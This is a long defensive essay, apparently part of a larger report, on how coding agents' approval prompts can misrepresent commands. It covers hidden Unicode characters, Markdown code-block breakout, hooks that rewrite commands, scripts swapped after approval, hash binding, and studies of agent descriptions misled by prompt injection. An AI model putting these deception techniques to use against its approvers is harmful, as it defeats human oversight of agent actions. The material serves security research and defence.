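The wording suggests that Claude Code previously calculated the new contents itself and wrote them to the file without running `sed`. If so, the approved diff matched what reached the disk and met the display requirement, although the person wasn't approving the command the model had written.

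To show an accurate diff, the program simulating the edit has to reproduce `sed` exactly, and `sed` varies between systems. The macOS version requires a backup ending after `-i`. Given `sed -i s/80/8080/ app.conf`, it takes `s/80/8080/` as that ending, tries to read `app.conf` as its instructions and fails. A simulation based on the Linux version would show a diff for this command even though it doesn't work. On Linux, `sed -i` normally replaces a symbolic link with an ordinary file, while a simulated edit might follow the link and change its target.

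A `sed` instruction can also write to a second file or, in the GNU version common on Linux, run another program. A simulator must detect these cases and not simulate them. Miggo's *CVE 2025 64755* describes an earlier error in Claude Code's parsing of `sed` that let a command get past the read-only check and write to arbitrary files. That flaw was in the permission check, but the preview also depends on interpreting `sed` correctly.

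Showing a simulated diff and then running the real command would be the worst arrangement, because the person would approve one change and might get another. Anthropic's choice avoids this but hides the result. The entry doesn't include a reason for the change, but the drawback is easy to accept when the model can use the editing tool instead. That tool has an exact diff because the program itself makes the change.

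A tool could offer both views by showing the exact command for approval, with a diff below it labelled as a forecast. To produce the forecast, it can run the installed `sed` on a copy of the file. GNU `sed` has a `--sandbox` option that rejects instructions to run programs or to read or write other files, so the trial run can't do those things before the person approves the command. If the file changes while the prompt is open, the tool should recalculate the forecast.

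### One edit, drawn twice

Here is an edit to a shell script that stops when a file is missing. A plain prompt might show it like this:

```
scripts/check.sh

  12   for f in $files; do
- 13     test -f "$f" || exit 1
+ 13     test -f "$f" || exit 1
  14   done
```

With the resolved path, the permissions and the hidden character revealed, the same edit looks like this:

```
/home/ana/shared/check.sh     OUTSIDE THE PROJECT
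requested as scripts/check.sh
permissions: 644 to 755 (becomes executable)
1 hidden character, printed as \u{...}

  12   for f in $files; do
- 13     test -f "$f" || exit 1
+ 13     test -f "$f" ||\u{00A0}exit 1
  14   done
```

The `scripts` folder is a link to a folder that other projects may share. The new line has a no-break space before `exit`, so Bash doesn't recognise the command and the script continues when the file is missing.

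## At which point in the program should the text be made safe to display?

The same pending command can appear in several places, and the right escaping differs from one to the next. Suppose an agent proposes this command, which counts the lines in a test file that contain the HTML tag `<td>` and saves the number:

```
grep -c '<td>' __tests__/page.js > count.txt
```

A terminal correctly prints the command `grep -c '<td>' __tests__/page.js > count.txt`, which counts the lines containing `<td>`. An editor panel that renders Markdown and HTML turns `__tests__` into a bold "tests" and drops the `<td>`, because browsers ignore that tag outside a table. The person then sees `grep -c '' tests/page.js > count.txt`, a working command that counts every line of a file in a different folder.

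A developer might fix the missing tag by encoding the command for HTML as soon as it arrives, so that `<` becomes `&lt;` and `>` becomes `&gt;`. The panel then shows the tag, but the terminal shows `'&lt;td&gt;'`. If the encoded copy also reaches Bash, the `&` and `;` outside the quotation marks split the command. Bash searches for the wrong text in the background, then tries to run programs called `gt` and `count.txt`.

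### Each surface obeys different characters

| Where the command appears | What can change its appearance | How to show it faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Control characters and escape sequences | Print visible escapes |
| Web panel | `<`, `&` and runs of spaces | Insert the command as plain text and preserve its spaces |
| Markdown panel | The same, plus `_`, `*`, backticks and square brackets | Keep the command out of the Markdown converter |
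| Chat app on a phone | The app's own markup | Use a plain-text field if the app has one |
| Log file | Newlines, which start a new entry | Write each entry as one line of JSON |
| JSON stream | Quotation marks, backslashes and control characters below U+0020 | Use a JSON library |

Invisible characters also need labels wherever a person reads the command.

Chat apps are hard to handle because their markup varies. OpenClaw can forward approval prompts to Slack, Discord or Telegram, according to its *Exec approvals* documentation. Discord underlines text between double underscores, so `__tests__` can lose its underscores there.

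In a plain log, a command with a newline can add a line that looks like a separate entry, such as a record of an approval that never happened. Escape sequences in a log can also take effect months later, when someone prints the file in a terminal.

### Clean on entry or encode on display?

Cleaning text where it enters the program lets one function protect every later use, including a panel that another developer adds next year. OpenClaw's developers chose this approach for tool titles, which are never executed.

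A command is different because the program needs the original to run it. The code that receives the command also has no information about where it will be displayed. To make it safe everywhere, that code would have to remove every character that has a special meaning on any surface, including `<`, `>`, `&`, `_` and the backslash, which would break most useful shell commands. Keeping a cleaned copy only for display brings back the earlier problem of different commands looking the same.

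The entry point is a good place to refuse a command, but each surface should encode the original command itself. If the tool needs to change a command, for example to remove colour codes from a file name, it should replace the stored command before any rule, hook or prompt uses it, so that every surface and the shell receive the new string.

The weakness of this approach is that developers have to remember to apply it to every new surface. They can make mistakes less likely by giving commands their own data type, with separate functions for the terminal, HTML, JSON and the shell. In a language with strict types, passing such a command to an ordinary print function causes an error before the program runs.

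Sending all output to a surface through one piece of code also helps. Claude Code does this for hooks on macOS and Linux, where they have no direct access to the terminal. To set the window title or ring the bell, a hook returns the escape sequence, and Claude Code emits it only if everything in it is on a short allowlist, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Each surface should encode the text exactly once. Some HTML functions have an option that leaves existing codes such as `&lt;` unchanged, to avoid encoding them twice. With that option on, a command containing `<` looks the same as one containing the literal text `&lt;`.

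### Markdown and HTML in editor panels

Panels often put a command in a Markdown code block, which begins and ends with a line of three backticks. Inside the block, underscores and tags appear as typed. But if an agent uses a here-document to write a README that contains its own code block, the README's backticks can close the panel's block early. The panel then formats the rest of the command as ordinary Markdown.

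Checkmarx describes how an attacker could use this by injecting text that closes the code block, pushes the real command out of view with filler, and opens a new block containing something harmless such as `git status`. The company did not demonstrate the attack in any agent, though its researchers guess that a vulnerable one exists or will exist.

Checkmarx found a narrower problem in Copilot Chat, which it reported to Microsoft in October 2025. When Checkmarx asked the agent directly for a command containing Markdown, the dialog correctly showed the command in a code block while the user was deciding. The text rendered as Markdown only after the user approved or skipped the command. Checkmarx concludes that this caused "no additional risk" in this case, because the user had already decided.

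That seems right for the approval, but it makes the chat history a poor record, because someone who scrolls back to check what they allowed sees formatted text instead of the command. The formatting appears even if the user skips the command. If the panel loads images from the web, the markup could make it contact an outside server.

A Markdown code block can start with more than three backticks, and only a line with at least as many can close it. A tool can therefore find the longest run of backticks in the command and open the block with one more. Avoiding the Markdown converter is safer. In a web panel, the `textContent` property inserts a string as text, even if it contains tags, and the CSS setting `white-space: pre-wrap` preserves its spaces. The tool still has to label hidden characters before inserting the string.

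### Escapes in a JSON stream

The 26 October 2026 change to Claude Code's JSON output applies to both single results and continuous streams. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now writes DEL (U+007F), the C1 controls (U+0080 to U+009F) and Unicode's format characters inside strings as `\uXXXX` escapes, which leaves parsed values unchanged.

For example, the zero-width space in the earlier `safe.sh` command now appears in the stream as the six visible characters `\u200B`. A tag character needs two escapes because each escape holds only four digits, so the tag letter e becomes `\uDB40\uDC65`.

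This encoding protects someone who watches the raw stream in a terminal or opens it in an editor, but not someone using a phone client that reads the stream. Parsing restores the original characters, so the client has to encode them again for its own screen. The popular command-line program `jq` has the same problem because its `-r` option prints the parsed string, so an escape sequence in a command reaches the terminal intact.

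A readable label such as `[U+200B]` would be worse here because it would remain in the parsed value. A client that used that value to run or compare the command would then have the wrong string.

### What can change after the model writes the command

Snowflake, a data company, gives a harmless example of a hook that rewrites commands by putting `timeout 30` in front of every Bash command to stop it after 30 seconds. Even this can have an unexpected effect, because in `npm run build && npm test` the limit applies only to the build. The tool should therefore run such hooks before asking for approval and show the resulting command in the prompt. If anything rewrites the command later, the tool should ask again.

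Claude Code has a similar rule for its auto mode. If a hook changes a call that the automatic check on the server has reviewed, Claude Code can deny the call. The model can then submit the changed version for review. The hook can still block that version, but Claude Code ignores any further changes the hook makes, which Anthropic says is "so what runs is what the server reviewed". In many interactive sessions, however, command hooks from the user's settings or a plugin can normally change shell commands and file edits without this denial.

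Codex avoids one form of the problem because, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a hook that answers an approval request can allow or deny it but can't rewrite the command.

The shell also changes a command before running it. The command `rm -r "$OUT"/*` deletes the contents of the folder whose path is in the variable `OUT`. If `OUT` is empty, the command tries to delete everything on the disk. A prompt could show the variable's current value, but that value may be out of date if the command itself sets the variable before using it.

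Aliases and shell functions can make a familiar command name run something else. Since 30 October 2026, Claude Code's Bash tool has cleared any inherited alias or function called `which`, the command for finding where a program is located, but other names can still be redefined. For example, some hooks can write to a file that Claude Code runs as shell code before each Bash command. If that file defined a function called `npm`, `npm test` would run the function instead of the program.

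Files can change while the prompt is open. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a security advisory, describes how a caller could get approval in OpenClaw for `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script and run the new contents under the old approval. The command text stayed the same. OSV's *CVE-2026-32921* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and lists versions before 2026.3.8 as affected.

OpenClaw had a related flaw with program names. The shell finds a program such as `tr` by searching the folders listed in the `PATH` variable. Vulners' *OpenClaw*, a copy of another advisory, explains that the approval didn't record which program the name referred to, so a change to `PATH` could make the approved command run a different program.

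### Binding an approval to the exact action

If one program holds the command from the prompt to the execution, it can run its stored copy. A hash is useful when the prompt is sent elsewhere for approval, for example to a phone. The agent sends the prompt with an ID number and a hash of the exact action. The phone returns the decision with the same number and hash, but not the command, since its copy may have been encoded for display. The agent then recalculates the hash and refuses to run the action if the result differs from the hash the phone returned.

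The hash must cover the string that will run, not the displayed copy, or two commands that look alike could share an approval. It must also preserve the boundaries between arguments, because `rm "a b"` deletes one file and `rm a b` deletes two. Weng's prototype refused all three swapped actions in a small test, but Weng points out that binding works only if every route to execution passes through the check.

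When OpenClaw runs approved commands on a connected machine, the approval now covers the working folder, the exact arguments, any environment settings and, where applicable, the program's full path, as well as the command text. OpenClaw runs the stored plan and rejects the request if the command, folder, agent or session has changed since it asked for approval.

For a script, OpenClaw also tries to bind the approval to one local file, and denies the run if that file changes. If it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to create the approval. According to the documentation, this is best-effort and OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default, so only users who have tightened that setting get the protection.

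A hash of the command text covers none of these things:

- the values of variables, or functions defined before the command runs
- the program that a short name refers to
- the contents of a script, or of other files that the script loads
- code that the command downloads when it runs

Even if the tool adds a hash of the script, the file can still change in the short gap between the check and the interpreter opening it. The tool can prevent this by running a private copy of the script, but the script may then fail if it looks for other files in its own folder.

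### A test plan

The table below gives the expected results for a set of shell commands if the prompt always uses the backslash notation from the earlier sections. The second column applies to the terminal, the web panel and any chat app. The last column also applies to a log that stores each entry as JSON.

| Pending command | What the person should read | HTML sent to the panel | String in the JSON |
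|---|---|---|---|
| `rm a`, carriage return, `ls b` | A refusal that shows `rm a\x0Dls b` | `rm a\x0Dls b` | `rm a\rls b` |
| `rm a\x0Dls b`, typed as text | `rm a\\x0Dls b` | `rm a\\x0Dls b` | `rm a\\x0Dls b` |
| `echo a`, U+009B, `31m` | A refusal that shows `echo a\x9B31m` | `echo a\x9B31m` | `echo a\u009B31m` |
| `bash safe`, U+200B, `.sh` | `bash safe\u{200B}.sh` | `bash safe\u{200B}.sh` | `bash safe\u200B.sh` |
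| `npm`, U+00A0, `test` | `npm\u{00A0}test` | `npm\u{00A0}test` | `npm\u00A0test` |
| `cat report`, U+202E, `txt.sh` | A refusal that shows `cat report\u{202E}txt.sh` | `cat report\u{202E}txt.sh` | `cat report\u202Etxt.sh` |
| `grep '<td>' __tests__/a.js` | The same text | `grep '&lt;td&gt;' __tests__/a.js` | The same text |
| `echo '&lt;'` | The same text | `echo '&amp;lt;'` | The same text |

The JSON column escapes the no-break space (U+00A0) too, which Claude Code's changelog entry doesn't mention.

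A fixed table finds only the mistakes that someone thought of. An automated check can try every short combination of troublesome characters:

```
characters: a  l  t  x  0  D  space  backslash  &  ;  <  _
            tab  newline  carriage return  U+200B

for each surface:
    for every string of one to four of these characters:
        read back the command as the prompt or refusal displays it
        fail if it contains a raw character that needs an escape
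        fail if an earlier string produced the same display
```

That makes 69,904 strings per surface. Four characters are enough to compare a typed `\x0D` with a carriage return, or a typed `&lt;` with `<`. The check also catches a panel that merges two spaces or removes underscores. Labels such as `\u{200B}`, which has eight characters, are too long to be among these strings, so the test should also enter each of them as typed text.

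The test can read the display back with an in-memory terminal emulator and a headless browser. Text read from a browser still contains any zero-width characters, so a string comparison alone would treat two identical-looking commands as different. The check therefore looks for raw characters first. Look-alike letters need separate tests.

Other tests should cover what happens after the person answers. They can replace the shell with a small program that records exactly what it receives, then compare that record with the pending command. They should also add a hook that rewrites the command, edit a script while the prompt is open, and check the display again after the decision, which is when Copilot Chat's formatting changed.

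### A hook that rejects suspicious characters

Users don't have to wait for a vendor to change its prompt. In Claude Code, a hook can inspect each shell command and block it before the prompt appears. This Python script rejects control characters, format characters and unusual spaces:

```python
import json, sys, unicodedata

event = json.load(sys.stdin.buffer)
command = event["tool_input"]["command"]
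suspect = {"Cc", "Cf", "Co", "Cn", "Cs", "Zl", "Zp", "Zs"}

for place, ch in enumerate(command, start=1):
    if unicodedata.category(ch) in suspect and ch not in " \t\n":
        print(f"Blocked: U+{ord(ch):04X} at character {place}. "
              "Write it as a printable escape.", file=sys.stderr)
        sys.exit(2)
```

The two-letter codes are Unicode categories. The model receives the error message and can rewrite the command. The script also blocks the harmless emoji and Persian words described earlier. It covers fewer characters than the earlier detection set, but a user could add the Hangul filler, the blank Braille pattern and variation selectors by number.

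The user then registers the script in Claude Code's settings:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash|PowerShell",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3",
        "args": ["/home/ana/.claude/hooks/check_characters.py"],
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The matcher names both shells because a hook that matches only Bash never runs on a Windows machine without Git Bash. Without the `onFailure` line, which requires version 2.1.295 or later, Claude Code normally lets the command continue if the script is missing, crashes or takes too long. Anthropic suggests testing the line by leaving the script out, asking for a harmless `ls`, and confirming that Claude Code blocks it.

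It is also easy to use the wrong exit code. Code 2 blocks the command, but code 1, the usual error code, doesn't unless `onFailure` is set. Python's `sys.exit("Blocked")` prints the message and exits with code 1, so it doesn't block the command without that setting. Claude Code also runs matching hooks in parallel, so this script may inspect the original command while another hook rewrites it.

The same script should work in Codex, which also puts the command in `tool_input.command` and treats exit code 2 as a refusal. The user has to review and trust the hook before Codex will run it. OpenAI warns that hooks don't yet intercept every shell call. A Codex hook also can't return "ask" to let the user decide on a doubtful command, because Codex reports an error and continues with the call.

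Daniel Vaughan's sample hook for Codex has a bug that lets tag characters through. It converts the tool's arguments back to JSON with Python's `json.dumps` before searching them. By default, that function writes every non-ASCII character as a `\uXXXX` escape, so the search misses the tag characters. The hook should search the parsed strings instead. It also returns the decision "deny", while OpenAI's documentation lists "block" for that field, so anyone who copies the script should test it with a real tag character.

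## Should the prompt also explain what the command does?

A prompt can display this command perfectly, and most people still won't know what it does:

```
echo bnBtIHRlc3Q= | base64 -d | bash
```

The middle program decodes the block of letters, and Bash runs the result. Here the result is `npm test`, which is usually harmless, but the reader has to decode the text to find that out. Base64 writes data in ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, so character filters don't catch it.

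When a command runs a local file, users can't tell what it will do from the command alone, however carefully they read it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles the project again. What `clean` deletes depends on a file named `Makefile`. In one of the paper's two sample projects it deletes only the `build` folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and the Git history.

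Both commands meet the display requirement because the person sees exactly what will run. Weng also treats comprehension as a separate question and leaves it to future studies with people. An accurate display is still useful when a command is unreadable, because the person knows that they can't read it and can refuse it or ask about it.

### The agent's one-line description

The easiest way to explain a command is to have the model describe it in a sentence. Anthropic's documentation shows a Claude Code prompt with the description "Run the test suite" beside the command `npm test`. The description is more informative than the command, because `npm test` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file lists under "test", and the model may have read that file. The model can also state the command's purpose, which a program usually can't work out from the text.

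But if text in a file has misled the model, the model's description of the command may be misleading too. Even without such text, a model that misinterprets a script will describe it incorrectly.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested how well approvers catch attacks when they rely on such descriptions. It used 15 language models as approvers and gave them 23 requests that contained an attack and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that listed the call's real arguments and put the agent's description in a box marked untrusted. In one case, the description of an email left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the description and refused it when they saw the card.

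The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, while they refused none when shown the descriptions. Most of those refusals occurred because the test used placeholder text instead of real messages. The models cited that text in 88 of the 103 refusals.

Coding agents usually show the command as well as the description, so the case where both are on the screen matters more. Removing the description from the card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of the 15 models. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver that believes the agent's description whenever it sees one. Against that approver, attacks with a false description succeeded 54% of the time, with or without the card's facts, and 5% of the time when the description was removed. The simulation shows what happens if a person reads only the description, but not how many people do that.

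The best evidence from people comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, while those who also saw the exact arguments approved 43.3%. Approvals were bound to stay high even with the arguments shown, because two-thirds of the unsafe requests were unsafe due to an earlier step that the arguments alone couldn't reveal. Only 20 volunteers used each version of the prompt, and the requests concerned email, documents and purchasing, not shell commands.

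### Labelling the description as a claim

A tool can keep the description if the reader can tell that the agent wrote it. Kodathala and colleagues built a card that labels the agent's text as untrusted and keeps it collapsed until the person opens it. A coding agent could use a milder heading, such as "Agent's description (not checked)", and put the description below the command. The label should use words, not just a colour.

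The tool should escape the description the same way it escapes the command, because a few line breaks could otherwise let the description imitate the tool's own headings. It can also set a strict length limit, since the description is never run and cutting it does little harm. The tool should ignore the description when deciding whether to ask for approval.

In Claude Code, users can press Ctrl+E on supported Bash and PowerShell prompts to get a longer explanation of the command and its risk without running it, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026). The handbook covers version 2.1.322, from November 2026. In Anthropic's picture of the prompt, the footer lists only Esc and Tab, so people who learn the keys from the screen may never find Ctrl+E.

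In the forum post *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a Cursor user asks for an option in the approval prompt that explains each argument, the order of the steps and the expected result. The user can already ask for this in the chat, but wants it in the prompt to avoid "approving opaque one-liners".

Showing an explanation only on request keeps ordinary prompts short. But if the model that wrote the description also writes the explanation, the same misleading text can distort both. A tool could instead use a fresh model that has not read the repository. That model couldn't explain what `make clean` deletes without reading the `Makefile`, which would expose it to untrusted text again. The command itself can also contain a comment aimed at the second model.

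Soldani lists questions to ask before approving a command, including which files, account or host it touches, whether it can be undone, and whether it could print a password or key. A program can determine some of these answers without a language model.

### Consent Integrity

Weng's design gives that job to a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts each action before the machine carries it out. Consent Integrity, in its ideal form, has four conditions:

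- **Truthful rendering:** the mediator works out what to show from the action itself, never from the agent's account of it.
- **Faithfulness:** the prompt includes the facts that matter for security, even if an encoding hides them. These are network connections, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible deletion, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the trusted workspace.
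- **Trusted path:** the agent cannot draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it.
- **Binding to execution:** the approval permits only the action on the screen, which the prototype enforces with a hash.

The faithfulness condition requires much more than an exact copy of the command. If the encoded text at the start of this section decoded to a command that read a password file, the prompt would have to mention that file.

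No program can work out what every command will do, and compiled programs are especially hard to inspect. Weng therefore sets a weaker requirement that depends on the analyzer used. The prompt must include every relevant fact the analyzer can reliably extract, and it must mark as uninspectable or high-risk anything the analyzer can't classify. The aim is to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which a security-relevant action runs without the mediator having shown either the relevant fact or a warning.

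Claude Code applies a similar rule when it decides whether to ask for approval. If it can't fully parse a shell command, it asks instead of treating the command as read-only, and it always handles commands of more than 10,000 characters this way. The person reviewing the command still has to work out what it does.

### What the prototype does

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It removes padding, decodes layers of base64 or hexadecimal, and extracts facts from the result. For a command such as `python3 deploy.py`, it also reads the script. It clears the script only if every operation in it is on a limited list. A script that can start other programs or use the network gets a specific warning or the uninspectable mark.

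The prototype also tracks where files came from. If the agent downloads a file and later runs it, the prompt shows that the command runs code from the network. The prototype trusts files produced by a local build because it trusts the build tool. This is a weakness, since a build can include packages from strangers.

In one example, the agent describes a command as applying editor settings, but the prototype decodes one layer of text and reports that the command would run code from the network. This analysis takes 0.056 milliseconds on average, so it would not noticeably delay the prompt.

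The prototype contains the analyzer, the code that writes the prompt, and the binding. It assumes, but does not enforce, that every action passes through the mediator and that the agent can't interfere with the prompt. Enforcing the first assumption would need help from the operating system. The second is hardest to guarantee in an ordinary terminal on a shared machine. Weng also tested the prototype on a program that imitates a deceptive agent rather than on a commercial agent. The results therefore measure how well the analysis works and don't establish how secure a complete tool would be.

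The prototype explained 17 of 22 malicious commands, marked the other five uninspectable, and raised no false alarms on ten harmless ones. Weng built this test set alongside the analyzer and warns against relying on it. An earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test set but missed common abuses.

### One trust list behind two results

A harder test used GTFOBins, a community catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read a protected file. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands covering 478 programs. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 commands. It marked another 792 (about 60%) as uninspectable, so the person would get a warning but no explanation of what was wrong. It let the remaining 133 (10%) through without a warning.

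The 10.0% includes some mild cases. Of its 133 commands, 85 wrote to scratch folders such as `/tmp`, 19 wrote files inside the project that would matter only if a later step used them, and 8 did something basic such as creating a folder. The remaining 21, or 1.6% of the whole set, included ways to break out of text editors and pagers.

For everyday commands, Weng used tldr, a community collection of short usage examples. The prototype marked 87.0% of the 28,798 commands uninspectable and let only 4.1% run without a prompt. By Weng's count, 83.4% of the uninspectable commands were marked that way because the tool was not on the prototype's trust list.

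The trust list contains the tools that may run without a prompt if the analyzer finds nothing wrong. For example, people use pagers to read long text, but many pagers can also start a shell. If a pager is on the list, reading a file needs no approval, but the analyzer may miss an attempt to start a shell. If the pager is off the list, both actions cause a prompt. A longer list would lower the 87.0% and raise the 10.0%, and a shorter one would do the reverse.

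A more detailed list improves the trade-off. Claude Code's built-in list of read-only commands includes `find`, but in manual mode `find` still needs approval when an option such as `-delete` makes it change files. Someone has to write such exceptions for each program and update them when the program gains an option. Weng, who compares this work to a treadmill, reduced silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% with similar improvements, mainly by detecting writes outside the workspace.

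The tldr examples come from 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, but a coding agent is likely to run the same few dozen repeatedly. If those were on the list, a developer would see the mark on far fewer than 87 in 100 commands in daily use. The 10.0% doesn't predict the rate of successful attacks, because the catalogue doesn't show how often people use each method.

Still, if a warning appears on most harmless commands, people have little reason to stop when it appears on a harmful one. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably fine, so users weren't necessarily careless, but approving has become routine. A tool should therefore reserve "uninspectable" for commands it has tried and failed to analyse. For an unfamiliar program, it can print a plainer note, such as "no information about this program".

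### Running the command first

Another way to find out what `make clean` deletes is to run it on a copy. Wu and colleagues built Caper to do this. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, disconnects the network and runs the command. It then lists the files that changed, attempts to connect to the network, and reads of passwords or keys. A language model compares this report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

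The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins with a blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
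| The same, plus the effects seen in the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction prevented harm at least as well as the trial run, but it left the model too uncertain to approve the harmless tools. The trial run removed nearly all the false alarms, which are also the main drawback of Weng's approach.

The approver in this test was a model, and a person might react differently to the same report. Wu and colleagues ran each task once and didn't test programs that detect the sandbox or delay their harm. A command that needs the network may also fail in the trial run before it does anything revealing. On a separate set of tasks, the sandbox added only about half a second to each allowed command, and the median report was just 0.9 kilobytes, which could fit on one screen.

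### Choosing what to show

| Design | What the reader gains | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | The exact text | It doesn't, but an opaque command stays opaque |
| Command and the agent's description | The purpose, in plain language | The model may be mistaken or deceived |
| Command and facts from a separate program | Decoded text, affected files, network addresses | The program may miss something, and the reader may take its silence as approval |

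Showing only the command is enough for `npm test` in a project the developer knows well, and it is the easiest design to get right. The agent's description is the most readable addition and takes almost no effort, but it can't protect against a misled agent. Extracted facts help most with scripts and encoded text, where the other two designs are weakest.

The study with 80 volunteers gives some support to showing extracted facts. Volunteers approved 32.5% of unsafe requests when they saw the arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the same information was arranged around a one-sentence statement of the consequence. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the statement and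 16.3 seconds with only a description. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

The statements in the study were all correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could make people trust the system too much, and they propose a further study to test this. A prompt should therefore list what the program found and what it couldn't check, and never reduce its findings to "safe".

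A coding agent can use all three kinds of text if it keeps them apart. For the second sample project, the prompt could look like this:

```
COMMAND
  make clean && make

FOUND IN A TRIAL RUN (no network)
  deleted src/ and .git/
  stopped with an error before compiling

AGENT'S DESCRIPTION (not checked)
  Remove old build files and compile again
```

The description matches what the user asked for, and it may well match the model's own prediction of what the command will do. A tool without a sandbox could still read the `Makefile` and print the lines under `clean`. If it couldn't interpret them, the middle part should read "could not determine what `clean` deletes", because a blank there would suggest that the command is safe.

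## Do vendors treat a misleading approval prompt as a security flaw?

Some vendors have published security advisories for misleading approval prompts, while others have closed similar reports without publishing one. The table lists ten responses to problems described earlier, with dates from Tracebit, Checkmarx, Wiz and OSV. Each date is the day the researchers first reported the problem, except for OpenClaw, where it is the day the record appeared in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

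| Date | Product | Classification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Gemini CLI | P2/S4, raised to P1/S1 on 23 July | Fixed on 25 July |
| 28 August 2025 | Claude Code (forged dialogs) | "Informative", outside the threat model | No fix in Checkmarx's timeline |
| 15 October 2025 | Copilot Chat | Not a vulnerability | Closed on 4 November without a fix |
| 12 February 2026 | Augment | None announced | No fix by 8 July |
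| 14 February 2026 | Claude Code (links) | "Informative", outside the threat model | Current versions resolve links and warn |
| 26 February 2026 | Google Antigravity | Accepted, CVE undecided on 8 July | Fixed on 22 May |
| 27 February 2026 | Cursor | CVE-2026-50549, critical | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| 2 March 2026 | Windsurf | None announced | No fix by 8 July |
| 5 March 2026 | Amazon Q Developer | CVE-2026-12958, high | Fixed on 27 May |
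| 10 April 2026 | OpenClaw | CVE-2026-35651, medium | Fixed in version 2026.3.25 |

Google rates bugs for priority (P) and severity (S), each on a scale from 0, the most urgent, to 4. It first gave Tracebit's report the lowest severity rating, S4. It raised the rating 26 days later and released the fix two days after that. Tracebit gives no reason for the change, but notes that several other people had found the command-checking flaw in the meantime. Because the report combined that flaw with the display fault, the final rating doesn't show how Google would have judged a misleading display alone.

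OpenClaw's rating of 5.3 comes from CVSS, a standard formula that scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In the record, which the security company VulnCheck assigned, the score reflects a small loss of integrity and no effect on confidentiality or other systems. It seems to cover only the false text on the screen, not what a deceived person might then approve. Wiz's ratings for GhostApproval include the consequences, since an attacker whose login key ends up on the machine can take it over. This difference probably explains much of the gap between "medium" and "critical".

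Anthropic publishes advisories when Claude Code can bypass the question of whether the user trusts a folder. *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* (Crosley, 2026) cites two such advisories, from March and April 2026, each rated 7.7. In the March case, Claude Code read a settings file from the repository before checking for trust, and a line in that file was enough to pass the check. In the Checkmarx and Wiz cases, the prompt did appear but misled the user, and Anthropic did not treat this as a vulnerability.

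### The vendors' case

Anthropic told Wiz that the link attack "falls outside our current threat model" (the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand) because the user had consented twice, by trusting the directory at the start of the session and by approving the edit. It gave a similar reply about the settings files described in Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, which can start programs, saying that accepting "Yes, I trust this folder" means consenting to the project's entire configuration.

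Microsoft also relied on trust in its reply to Checkmarx. Its severity rules assume that people review and trust the code they choose to run. Microsoft added that the Copilot Chat behavior needed several non-default user actions, didn't reproduce reliably and came with warnings. The decision is easy to defend because the formatting changed only after the user had answered, but it gives little evidence of how Microsoft would classify a prompt that misled people before they answered.

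Google told Tracebit that its security model for Gemini CLI centres on several layers of sandboxing, with support for Docker, Podman and macOS Seatbelt. It said that anyone who runs the tool without a sandbox sees a permanent red warning.

The argument from trust has some merit. In a malicious repository, even `npm test` can run the attacker's code, so the attacker doesn't need a forged prompt. A vendor can't promise safety in a folder of malicious code, and it has to limit what it counts as a security flaw.

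### The researchers' case

Vendors present the approval prompt as a safeguard against prompt injection. Anthropic's security documentation lists explicit approval in Manual mode as a core protection against it. Checkmarx quotes Google describing human approval as a "final safeguard" against the results of a successful prompt injection. Checkmarx also notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, recommends human approval against two of its top ten risks for language models.

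The fact that an attacker must mislead the model first doesn't excuse a misleading approval prompt, because guarding against a misled model is one of the main reasons for having the prompt.

The same Anthropic documentation makes users responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them. Wiz responds to this kind of argument by saying that nobody can make a meaningful decision about an edit to `project_settings.json` when the edit will land in a different file. Adversa AI similarly objects that the trust dialog, which comes one step earlier, doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to, though the company doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the line.

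Wiz says "the majority of vendors" treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it, but its table shows that three of the six had done so. One of those was AWS, whose Amazon Q wrote to the file before asking for approval, so its fix isn't evidence about misleading prompts. Among the three products that asked first but named the wrong file, Google and Cursor accepted the report and Anthropic rejected it. Wiz doesn't claim to have settled the question.

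### A developer without a sandbox

Tracebit considers it realistic for a developer to download a job applicant's project and ask Gemini CLI, running without a sandbox, to describe it.

The developer is using the agent to review the code, so they can't reasonably have reviewed it before trusting the folder. Choosing to trust it mostly means they want to use the tool. Tracebit's attack didn't require the user to trust the folder, only to allow `grep`.

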